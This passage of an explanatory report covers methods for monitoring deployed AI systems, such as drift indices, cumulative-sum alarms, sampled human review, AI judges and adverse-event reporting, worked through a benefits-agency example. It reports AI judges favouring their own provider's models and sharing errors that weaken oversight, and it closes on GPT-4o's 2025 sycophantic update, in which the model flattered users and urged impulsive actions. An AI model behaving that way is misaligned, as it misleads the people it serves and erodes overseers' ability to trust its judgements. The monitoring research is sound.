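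PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

The index is zero if no share has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. The rule concerns the size of the change and has nothing to do with its effect on errors, as two invented months at the benefits agency illustrate:

| | Error rate in group | Baseline share | Share in March | Share in April |
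|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 1.5% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Self-employed | 6.5% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| No recent work | 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 45% |
| **Index** | | | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| **Overall error rate** | | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

In March the share of self-employed applicants doubles and the system makes 50 more errors a day, but the index stays below the usual warning level. In April the index is far above that level, but the error rate has not changed because the system handles both of the affected groups equally well. After a change in the income limit, the index could be zero while errors multiplied.

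Input drift is still worth measuring. The agency can calculate it the same day without paying anyone to read a file, and with a breakdown by group, March's reviewers would know to look at the self-employed. But it is a poor alarm because it can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

### An alarm for small, lasting changes

The override rate is closer to what the agency cares about. Suppose its reviewers normally reverse 2% of the decisions in their daily sample, or four of the 200. By chance alone, the number will usually vary between one and eight. A fault like the misread payslip format, which adds about 100 wrong decisions a day, would raise the average only to six, too small a change to notice from one day's figures.

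The statistician E. S. Page published a solution for factory inspection in 1954, the cumulative sum. Instead of judging each day separately, it adds up the daily deviations:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here xₜ is the day's override rate in per cent, m is the normal rate and k is an allowance for small deviations that the agency is willing to ignore. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h.

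If m = 2, k = 0.5 and h = 3, and the rate rises to 3% and stays there, each day adds 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the sum S. S equals the threshold of 3 after six days and exceeds it on day 7, when it reaches 3.5 and triggers the alarm. On a normal day, with a rate of 2%, S falls by 0.5, but it can't fall below zero, so a long good spell can't build up a negative sum that would hide a later fault.

Real override rates jump around, so the alarm will sometimes come early, sometimes late and sometimes for no reason. For 200 independent files a day, the averages in working days are:

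| Threshold h | Wait for a false alarm, rate still 2% | Delay after the rate rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 | 5 |
| 3 | 115 | 7 |
| 5 | about 725 | 11 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 cuts false alarms from about two a year to one every three years. It also delays the real alarm by four days, during which the system makes another 400 wrong decisions. Any method's false alarms can be reduced only by accepting a longer delay, but some methods have shorter delays than others at the same false alarm rate. If the agency instead raised an alarm on any day with ten or more overrides, false alarms would be about as rare as with h = 3, but the agency would take 12 days on average to notice the rise.

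The calculation also assumes that reviewers find every error. If they find half, the same fault raises the override rate from 1% to 1.5%. With m = 1 and k still at 0.5, an average day then adds nothing to the sum, and the alarm goes off only by chance. A smaller k would let the sum detect the fault again but would cause more false alarms. The agency might also run a second sum to detect a falling override rate, which could mean that the system has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking its decisions.

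False alarms become more frequent when an organisation monitors many groups separately. With 50 alarms for different regions and age bands, each set to give one false alarm every 115 days, staff would face a false alarm every two or three days. They could start to dismiss alarms, much as tired approvers dismiss permission requests.

### When the right answer arrives late or never

An override rate measures how often reviewers disagree with the system, which is only a substitute for the true error rate. The true rate is often impossible to measure. Rao and colleagues quote research which found that correct answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. A lender learns within a few years which approved borrowers default, but never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. At the benefits agency, people who were wrongly refused may appeal, but those who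 were wrongly paid have good reason not to report the error, so appeals alone would reveal wrongful refusals and miss wrongful payments.

One response is to have a second AI model judge the cases that no person has time to read. The obvious danger is that this model makes mistakes of its own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of human judgements to correct for them. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

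error rate = model's rate on unreviewed cases + (human rate on reviewed cases − model's rate on the same cases)

Suppose the second model marks 5% of 3,000 unreviewed benefit decisions as wrong. On the 200 decisions that people also reviewed, it marks 6% as wrong and the people mark 4%. The model overstates the error rate by two percentage points there, so the corrected estimate for the unreviewed decisions is 3%. This estimate is right on average no matter how poor the second model is, but a poor model makes it noisier. The full method learns from past cases how much weight to give the model.

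Zhang and colleagues then calculate a cautious lower limit for the system's average error rate since deployment, and a cautious upper limit for its normal rate. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The limits are valid at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the user sets, however often anyone checks. A cumulative sum, by contrast, will eventually raise a false alarm. The main experiments set that level high, at 25%.

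The gains were real but modest. In each experiment the monitor received one human-labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones per time step:

| Test | Harm passes the tolerance | Alarm with human labels only | Alarm with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images that grow noisier | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Language model facing harder questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

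Better second models shortened the delay. In the language model test, the alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest second model tried and at step 450 with the strongest. Even one human judgement per step was useful. A rival method that used no human labels never raised an alarm in the image test. Zhang and colleagues add that such methods can guarantee few false alarms only by making hard-to-check assumptions about the system's confidence scores.

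Averaging over the whole time since deployment is slow to reveal changes in long-running systems. If the benefits system made 2% errors for 500 working days and then 3%, its average would need another 500 days to reach 2.5%. Zhang and colleagues aim to detect persistent decline and acknowledge that other methods suit sudden failures better. The agency could restart the average every quarter, but the limit on false alarms would then apply to each quarter separately. The human judgements must also come from randomly chosen cases. If people review only appeals, the correction will reflect the kind of person who appeals.

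Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, take a related approach and also let the monitor choose which cases to send for labelling. The choice is still partly random, but some cases are more likely to be chosen than others. This could save reviewers' time where most files are easy.

None of these alarms identifies what went wrong. Banerjee and Raju (2026) make this criticism of prediction-powered monitoring and similar methods in *CENTRY*. They propose a model that would attribute risk to data, hardware or software, but so far they have given only an illustrative example. In the meantime, an analyst can look for the cause in the log, provided somebody recorded the software version and kept the payslips. If most of the overridden refusals came from one version and one payslip format, the cause is fairly clear.

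### When acting on a prediction hides its errors

An outcome can be misleading even when it arrives on time, because people acted on the prediction. For example, a hospital system might warn doctors when a patient is likely to deteriorate within a day. If it flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without extra care, and the doctors prevent 20 of these cases, the log will show ten patients who deteriorated and 90 apparent false alarms. Only 70 of those alarms were false, and each additional case the doctors prevent would make the system look less accurate.

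If the provider retrains the system on this log, the new version may learn that such patients are safe and stop flagging them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a similar case, in which a model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Hospitals knew that these patients were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have discharged some of its most vulnerable patients.

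A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome that makes it look correct. If a system wrongly predicts that a patient in a coma will not recover, and doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, the patient dies and the log shows a correct prediction. No alarm based on outcomes could detect this mistake, however many cases it covered.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The rule does not cover systems that no longer learn, even though their outcome records can be just as misleading.

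Recording the human action helps here, because an analyst can then separate flagged patients who received extra care from those who did not. The comparison is imperfect, since doctors give extra care to the patients who look sickest. A hospital can also log a new version's predictions for a few weeks without showing them to anyone, and see what happens under ordinary care. That works before the system goes into use, but it is hard to justify once doctors believe the warnings save lives. After that, the best evidence may come from specialists who reread a sample of case notes and judge whether each prediction was reasonable at the time.

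### What practitioners lack

These methods are well developed on paper, and the people who have to run monitoring report that practice is some way behind. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025, with federal agencies, outside experts and members of a NIST consortium, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
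- operations: whether the service runs reliably
- human factors: how people and the system interact
- security: whether it resists attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and rules
- large-scale impacts: its wider effects on people

Drift and missing outcomes come under functionality, where participants seemed more troubled by how to measure than by what to measure. They had no agreed baselines and no agreement on how large a deviation should trigger a review. Across all six categories, they reported a lack of trusted standards and guidelines for methods and tools. One asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring products on sale. Others said that logs were scattered across many computers, that thorough monitoring was expensive and that it was hard to hire people who could do it.

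Human factors came up more in the workshop than in the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. One participant raised a general form of the hospital's problem, asking how drift monitoring changes when people intervene quickly in response to its findings.

The report collects concerns from people who chose or were invited to attend, and it focuses particularly on generative AI. It doesn't measure how many organisations have any given problem. This matters most for its most worrying observation, that it is unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". One participant made this remark, although Rao and colleagues also cite research on the lack of standard procedures for reporting flaws. An agency can at least avoid the problem easily by writing down, when it sets the alarm threshold, who receives the alarm, how soon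 they must look into it and whether they may suspend the system.

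## Human review of a sample of decisions

The alarms in the last section depend on people who reread past decisions and note where they would have decided differently. The benefits agency rereads 200 files a day, or 2% of the total. What it can learn from them depends on how it picks the files, what it shows the reviewers and how many mistakes they notice.

### From picking a file to fixing the mistake

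Human review of sampled decisions predates AI. State agencies decide who qualifies for SNAP, the US food benefits programme, and then recheck a sample of their own decisions. Together they recheck about 50,000 cases a year, according to *SNAP Quality Control* from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The USDA, which oversees the programme, then rechecks about half of those. An agency that uses an AI system could take similar steps.

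A computer should select files for review only after the system has decided them, so that nobody can take special care over those files. Under federal rules published in the eCFR, an online edition of US regulations, states draw one SNAP sample from households that receive benefits and another from households that they refused or cut off. The second sample is needed to find wrongful refusals, since the first includes only households that receive benefits.

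The reviewer should then judge the case without knowing the original decision. The eCFR rules exclude reviewers who already know the household or the decision. At the benefits agency, a reviewer would get the application, payslip and tax record, decide whether to grant the benefit, and only then see what the system decided.

Reviewers can agree with a system's answer much more often when they see it before making their own decision. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label quotes from community conversations by theme. When five people labelled each quote unaided, their majority choices overlapped with 40% of the labels suggested by the AI model GPT-4. When others saw the suggestions first, the overlap was 81% to 87%. GPT-4's measured accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels had not changed. The reviewers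 were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, so specialists applying written income rules would probably be influenced less. But an agency that shows reviewers the system's answer can't tell how much of their agreement is due to deference.

Reviewers also disagree with one another. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* cites a summary of 116 studies in which a second pathologist differed from the first in a median of 18.3% of cases. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases by heart risk. Their agreement with the consensus answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93 on the kappa scale, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the agency had hired the lowest-scoring clinician, the error rate it measured would mostly reflect that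 person's mistakes.

A second reviewer should therefore judge each disputed file, also without seeing the earlier answers. If the two reviewers disagree, a senior colleague can decide. Some undisputed files should also go to a second reviewer, because otherwise nobody will find the cases where the first reviewer and the system made the same mistake.

Staff then need to classify the error, preferably using definitions they wrote beforehand. The pathology summary found 81 different definitions of a major discrepancy, which makes its 5.9% figure for them hard to interpret. The agency could record the effect on the applicant separately from the cause, since a misread payslip may lead to either a wrongful refusal or an underpayment of two pounds.

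The last step is to act on the result. States must repay SNAP households that they underpaid and recover overpayments, and a state with an error rate of 6% or more must produce a plan to lower it. This is less useful when results are slow, and the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* warns that states may not know how they are doing until it is too late. Measuring errors also does not guarantee that they become rare. FOX 4's *USDA* (2026) gives a national error rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments.

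### Random, stratified and triggered samples

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of review. In a stratified sample, staff divide the decisions into groups and draw a chosen number at random from each. In a triggered sample, they review decisions with a warning sign, such as a low confidence score or an unusually large payment.

Suppose the benefits system reports low confidence on 1,000 of its 10,000 daily decisions and gets 11% of those wrong. It gets 1% of the other 9,000 wrong, so the overall error rate is 2%. The agency could spend its 200 daily reviews in three ways:

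| Sample | Low-confidence files read | Other files read | Errors in the files, on average | Overall error rate it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 180 | 4 | 2%, give or take 1 point |
| Stratified | 100 | 100 | 12 | 2%, give or take 0.9 points |
| Triggered | 200 | 0 | 22 | None |

The triggered sample contains the most errors but gives no information about the day's other 9,000 decisions. If staff read all 1,000 low-confidence files and found 110 errors, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.1%, if every other decision was right, to 91.1%, if every other decision was wrong. Reporting 11% as the system's error rate would be a mistake, because that is the rate among the low-confidence files only.

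Pathologists at one US institution tried both random and focused review. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Focused review is more effective than random review* reports that they found errors in 2.6% of nearly 7,500 randomly chosen cases and in 13.2% of 380 cases chosen for focused review from five specialties. Focused review was better for finding errors, but someone who saw only its results would think the laboratory's error rate was about five times higher than it was.

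The stratified sample can estimate the overall rate because staff know how many decisions are in each group. They multiply each group's error rate by its share of all decisions:

overall error rate = 10% × 11% + 90% × 1% = 2%

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works even if the system's confidence scores are badly wrong, because the scores only sort the cases into groups. Poor scores make the groups less useful but do not bias the estimate. How reviews are divided between the groups matters more. In simulated audits of the AI model GPT-5.5 with 200 human checks, dividing the checks equally between confidence groups gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. Dividing them in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.5 points, because the model was highly confident about most of its answers and an equal split assigned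 too many checks to small groups.

Every decision needs some chance of review, and staff must know what that chance was. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human auditing as the default because the audit's validity depends on a selection rule that the auditor controls.

### What a clean sample proves

A sample with no errors in it does not mean that the system makes none. If the true error rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that remains plausible, set this chance to 5%:

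(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if the true error rate were higher than 3/n, a sample of n decisions with no errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who reported series of operations with no complications.

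| Cases reviewed, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong decisions a day still possible at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

At 200 files a day, the agency needs 15 working days to review 3,000. The system must stay the same throughout, so a software update on day ten would mean starting the review again. The upper limit on the error rate also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, and the system could still be making up to 12 or 13 wrong decisions a day even if reviewers found no errors in 3,000 files.

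A small sample with no errors can easily give false reassurance. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a project in which an AI model extracted data from clinical trial plans. Two experts checked the 40 items on which the model was least confident and confirmed 35. They also checked 24 random items from the rest and confirmed them all. The project team concluded that the data were about as accurate as data from fully manual extraction. But a random sample of 24 items could contain no errors even if the error rate were almost 12%.

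### How long an error goes unnoticed

An agency also needs to know how many people an error will affect before a reviewer first catches one. Suppose the agency reviews a fraction s of decisions at random, and a reviewer who reads a wrong decision recognises it with probability d. Each error then has a chance s × d of being caught. The chance that the first catch is error number k is

(1 − sd)ᵏ⁻¹ × sd

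because the first k − 1 errors must slip through. The average of k, which counts the errors up to and including the first one caught, is

1/(s × d)

With s = 2% and d = 0.8, that is 1/0.016, or 62.5 errors. With s = 10%, it is 12.5.

Suppose the system sometimes mistakes a disability payment for wages, and that this affects 0.1% of the agency's 10,000 daily decisions, or ten people a day. At s = 2%, reviewers will catch the first case after about six working days on average. At s = 10%, they will catch it after a little over one day. The larger sample detects the error sooner, but reviewers still read about 1,250 files for each error of this kind that they catch.

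The number of errors before the first catch varies widely around the average. At s = 2%, there is an even chance of a catch within 43 errors, but in one case out of 20 it takes more than 185, or nearly 19 days. A single catch may also look like a one-off, so it could take two or three before anyone suspects a pattern.

### What random samples miss

Rare, grave errors are the hardest to find by sampling. If one decision in 100,000 wrongly cuts off someone who then loses their home, the agency makes such an error every ten working days. With a 2% sample, reviewers would take 625 working days on average, about two and a half years, to catch the first one. For these cases the agency needs a trigger for review, such as any decision that stops payments to someone with rent arrears.

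Random samples also contain few cases from small groups. If 50 of the agency's daily applicants are refugees, it reviews about one of their files a day, or 20 a month. Even if none of those 20 contains an error, the system could still be getting up to 14% of refugees' cases wrong. The agency could fix this by using ten of its 200 daily reviews for refugees' files, or 200 a month, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

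State officials have a similar complaint about SNAP. According to the National Governors Association, they question whether the roughly 1,000 cases they sample per state each year represent everyone in the programme. That size is reasonable for a whole state, because a random sample of 1,000 measures a 10% rate of wrong cases to within about two percentage points, however large the state. But a group with 2% of the caseload contributes only about 20 cases, which is too few to draw conclusions about that group.

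A larger sample doesn't help when reviewers miss the same errors as the system. If the tax record is wrong, a reviewer who relies on it will repeat the system's mistake even without seeing the system's answer. For such errors d is close to zero, so the expected wait before a review catches one is extremely long. SNAP reviewers therefore check households' circumstances against several sources and interview the households directly. This makes each review more expensive, but it is the only method that works for some errors.

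A reviewer who always agrees with the system can have a high accuracy rate without catching any errors. If the system is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who accepts every decision gives the correct verdict on 98% of files. The important measure is how often the reviewer accepts wrong decisions, which an agency can estimate by planting errors, as it can for approvers.

### AI models as first reviewers

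Human reviewers can read only a small part of the output, so organisations increasingly use an AI model to judge the rest. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes a model that took 22 seconds to assess a summary of a patient's records, while physicians took about ten minutes. One participant in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues held asked how human annotation should work with AI judges.

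AI judges sometimes agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a model that classified an AI system's answers to real patients' questions about surgery. The model matched the physicians' verdict 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.85). In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of AI judges came within one point of clinicians' scores on 79% to 93% of ratings, depending on the quality they were rating, compared with 63% to 93% for pairs of clinicians. The panel did worst on clinical safety, which is probably where mistakes matter most.

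AI judges did poorly in other tests. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), they generally agreed with specialists about which system gave the best answers, but not about how the others ranked. Combining several judges still left the correlation with the specialists' rankings close to zero. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight models with physicians on five clinical tasks, and no model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 134 studies and reports moderate to strong agreement in many settings, but large differences by task, scoring rules and model.

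Clear criteria seem to help. The surgery study attributes part of its result to a well-defined classification scheme, and deciding benefits under written income rules is more like applying such a scheme than like ranking medical advice. An agency would still have to test its AI reviewer on its own files.

AI judges may also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted part of the user's last message from medical conversations and tested whether AI models noticed it was missing. Two clinicians independently reviewed 50 of the answers and found 52% and 70% appropriate, while four AI judges found between 66% and 84% appropriate. The AI judges therefore look much less lenient when compared with the second clinician than with the first. Afrasyab also found signs that judges favour models from their own provider. The evidence on this is mixed, since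 *Expert Evaluation* found strong self-preference in GPT-5.5 and *Scaling Clinical Judgment* found no systematic self-preference in three leading models.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model acting as a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and finds that this especially inflates the scores of models from the judge's own provider. More capable models may not solve this, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two AI overseers both accepted 13.3% of the false claims put to them.

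Adding more judges achieves surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the failure rate would be lower on routine files, but the correlation persisted on other tasks.

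People therefore have to check some of the cases the AI reviewer passes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labelled products for online shops, sent a single expert the 11% of cases on which AI judges disagreed. Assuming the expert was right, this cut the estimated error rate from 9.5% to 2.1%, and all the remaining errors were in cases where the judges had agreed. The project could estimate the number of these errors only because it had also audited a sample of the cases where the judges agreed.

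The benefits agency could do the same. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 10,000 decisions and flags half of the 200 wrong ones and 1.5% of the right ones. Staff would read the 247 flagged files and find up to 100 errors, compared with four in the random sample. They would also read 200 random files from the other 9,753, which would contain about two errors. Without those 200 files, the agency might conclude that it had found every error, when 100 wrong decisions a day were still getting through.

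The agency might then want to stop human checks on some decisions, such as grants that the AI reviewer passes with high confidence. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets out a way to choose a rule for which answers skip human review, so that the error rate among those answers stays below a limit with a stated probability. Experts must evaluate answers that the rule would release, because a good result on a sample of all decisions would prove little about the ones that nobody will check again.

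AI reviewers are less helpful for measuring the error rate than for finding errors, because people first have to use human judgements to measure how often the AI reviewer accepts right and wrong decisions. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairs of models, with one model answering multiple-choice questions and the other judging the answers. Even under favourable assumptions, the judge reduced the number of human checks needed in only six pairs. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but GPT-5.5's answers were correct about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well. Measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy with this judge would have taken four times as many human checks as using a random sample.

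## Feedback from operators, users and affected people

If an applicant's tax record is wrong, a reviewer who rereads the file will probably repeat the AI system's mistake, but the applicant may spot it when the refusal letter arrives. People who work with a system or are affected by its decisions often know things that the file doesn't contain. However, they choose whether to speak up, and those who do may not be representative, so their feedback is better for finding faults than for measuring how common those faults are.

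### Overrides by operators

Operators are the staff who use a system's output in their work, such as a doctor who receives its warnings or a handler at the benefits agency who takes over escalated cases. An override means a trained person has looked at a real case and disagreed with the output. If operators record their reasons, a handful of overrides may be enough to identify a fault.

When operators disagree with a system's output but do nothing, their disagreement goes unrecorded. The EDPS notes that some fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right, and others feel unqualified to challenge it. Some may stop looking at the output. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a triage tool that doctors find useless and ignore. Nobody reports it, because being unhelpful doesn't normally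 count as a malfunction.

A low override rate can mean that the system is accurate, that staff defer to it or that they ignore it. A high rate is also ambiguous because operators sometimes reject good advice, as many professionals did in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment. To interpret the rate, an agency needs to record whether staff opened the recommendation, and to have someone else judge a random sample of accepted and overridden cases without seeing the system's recommendation or the staff member's decision.

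### Ratings and comments by users

A rating takes one click, so a provider can collect many of them and notice within days that something has changed. Bad ratings are probably more informative than good ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) observes that a thumbs-down on a ChatGPT answer usually means something went wrong.

Users can only rate what they can judge. Someone who asks a benefits chatbot whether they qualify may prefer a friendly but wrong answer of yes to a correct no, and may not discover the mistake for weeks. People who have given up on the service don't rate it.

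### Complaints and appeals by affected people

Appeals supply new facts, for example that a job ended after the payslip on file was issued. They also produce a second decision, made by a person, that analysts can compare with the first. But many people with good reason to appeal never do.

Suppose the benefits system wrongly refuses 180 people a day, 120 of them fluent in English and 60 not. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second appeal, the agency receives 36 justified appeals from fluent speakers and three from the others. People with limited English suffer a third of the wrongful refusals but account for only one in 13 of the justified appeals. If the agency prioritised the problems that caused the most appeals, it would favour the people who already found it easiest to get help. Reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed would reveal the gap.

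### From one complaint to a changed system

A single complaint can expose a fault that affects hundreds of people, if somebody looks beyond the individual case. Suppose a woman with no job phones the benefits agency because it has refused her claim on the grounds that she earns too much.

The clerk who takes the call has to judge how urgent the case is and whether it points to a fault in the system. The caller has no other income, so a handler should look at her case the same day. The stated reason also contradicts the facts, which suggests a fault. If the clerk records only the urgency, the agency will treat the call as an ordinary appeal and pay her without learning of the possible fault.

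An analyst then retrieves the log of her case and finds that the system treated a monthly disability payment from an insurer as wages. The version that made this mistake went into use 20 working days earlier. The analyst searches all decisions since then for the same mistake and finds about 200 people affected, of whom perhaps six have complained.

While the software company works on a fix, the agency sends all files with disability payments to a handler. Before the new version goes into use, the company tests it on the 200 affected files and on several thousand others chosen at random. The second test matters because a version that ignores payments from insurers might also ignore the wages insurers pay their employees. Staff therefore examine every decision that changes.

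Finally, the agency pays the woman what it owes her and tells her what went wrong. It also reopens the other cases and writes to the people involved, most of whom never knew they had grounds for complaint. If the harm was serious enough, the agency may have to file an incident report with the authorities. Replying to people who complain matters because those who never hear what happened to their reports have little reason to send more. The tutors in Faas and colleagues' study had this problem.

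### Problem reports by professionals

Doctors, pharmacists and other professionals can also report a fault to someone outside their organisation, who may see the same problem at several sites. ECRI (2026), a US patient safety nonprofit, announced on 25 August that it was expanding its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI errors. The network, which dates from 1972, is free and confidential. Clinicians and hospitals can now use it to report suspected errors, wrong outputs and unsafe behaviour by AI tools, including mistakes caught before they reached a patient. ECRI triages and investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. When it identifies a safety risk, it also sends a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

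A reporting channel can't help with errors that nobody recognises. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and may not represent hospitals in general, but it is worrying that so many respondents in these jobs were unsure.

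Professionals also have older reasons for staying silent. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists failing to connect an injury with a device, not knowing how to report it, and a common culture of not reporting. 24x7's *AI in diagnosis, rural care gaps, preventable diseases* reports ECRI's warning that a culture of blame discourages healthcare workers from raising concerns.

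The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of medical device problems. Manufacturers, importers and healthcare facilities must report certain events to it, while clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. According to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, healthcare facilities send only about 0.5% of the reports and voluntary reporters about 0.7%. Companies therefore send nearly all the reports, although they have a commercial interest in how a problem looks and usually weren't there when it happened. The FDA also runs MedSun, a programme that collects reports from a network of more than 300 clinical facilities (FDA, 2026). Recruiting reporters seems more promising than waiting for volunteers, since the regulator can train recruits to recognise AI errors.

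### What the FDA's database can and cannot show

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed with the FDA between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting, and the database doesn't record how often anyone used each device, so the counts don't show that these were the worst products.

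Many reports also lacked basic facts, more often than reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Two of the paper's figures do not match its counts. It counts 610 reports with no information on whether the reporter was a health professional, which is 65% of 943, not the stated 73%. It also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in its table account for only 82%. The broader finding still holds with both figures corrected. Without a location, for instance, nobody can use the reports to check whether a device fails more often in hospitals whose patients differ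 from those in its training data.

The categories can also mislead. Each of the two reports classed as deaths either described the death as unrelated to the device or gave no indication that the device was involved. One reported injury followed a heart scan that wrongly came back negative, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst. A remote heart monitoring system had only two reports, but both were for failing to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could have been fatal.

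Later studies suggest that most AI devices generate no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events, all involving just 36 of 691 devices. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) gives a total of at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025. The totals differ partly because researchers have to decide for themselves which devices to count. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 regulators' databases and found that most did not mark which devices use AI and several were not open to the public.

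A lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 AI devices in the FDA's database and in manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing on 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 of those 826. The search may have missed reports filed under other names, but about half of the recalled devices seem to have had no recorded problem in either source. Reports were informative where they existed, since half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of those that appeared in neither.

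A sudden rise in reports is also hard to interpret. Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026) describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years when its manufacturer added AI in 2021. The FDA received eight reports about it before the change and at least 100 afterwards. The current owner told Reuters (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*) that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. That is true of each report on its own, but such a large increase seems a good reason to investigate. Without the number of operations before and after the change, though, the increase cannot establish that the AI caused the injuries. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of safety in healthcare AI, concludes that such reports give no reliable estimate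 of how often AI harms patients.

Even perfect reporting would miss some faults. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. An 80% chance allows for some healthy patients, so no single result is clearly wrong and nobody has a malfunction to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for adverse event reporting as a first step in governing AI more generally. A system that copied the FDA's form would miss the same kind of fault, so it would also need statistics from each provider.

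### When feedback becomes training data

A provider can damage a system by training it on feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

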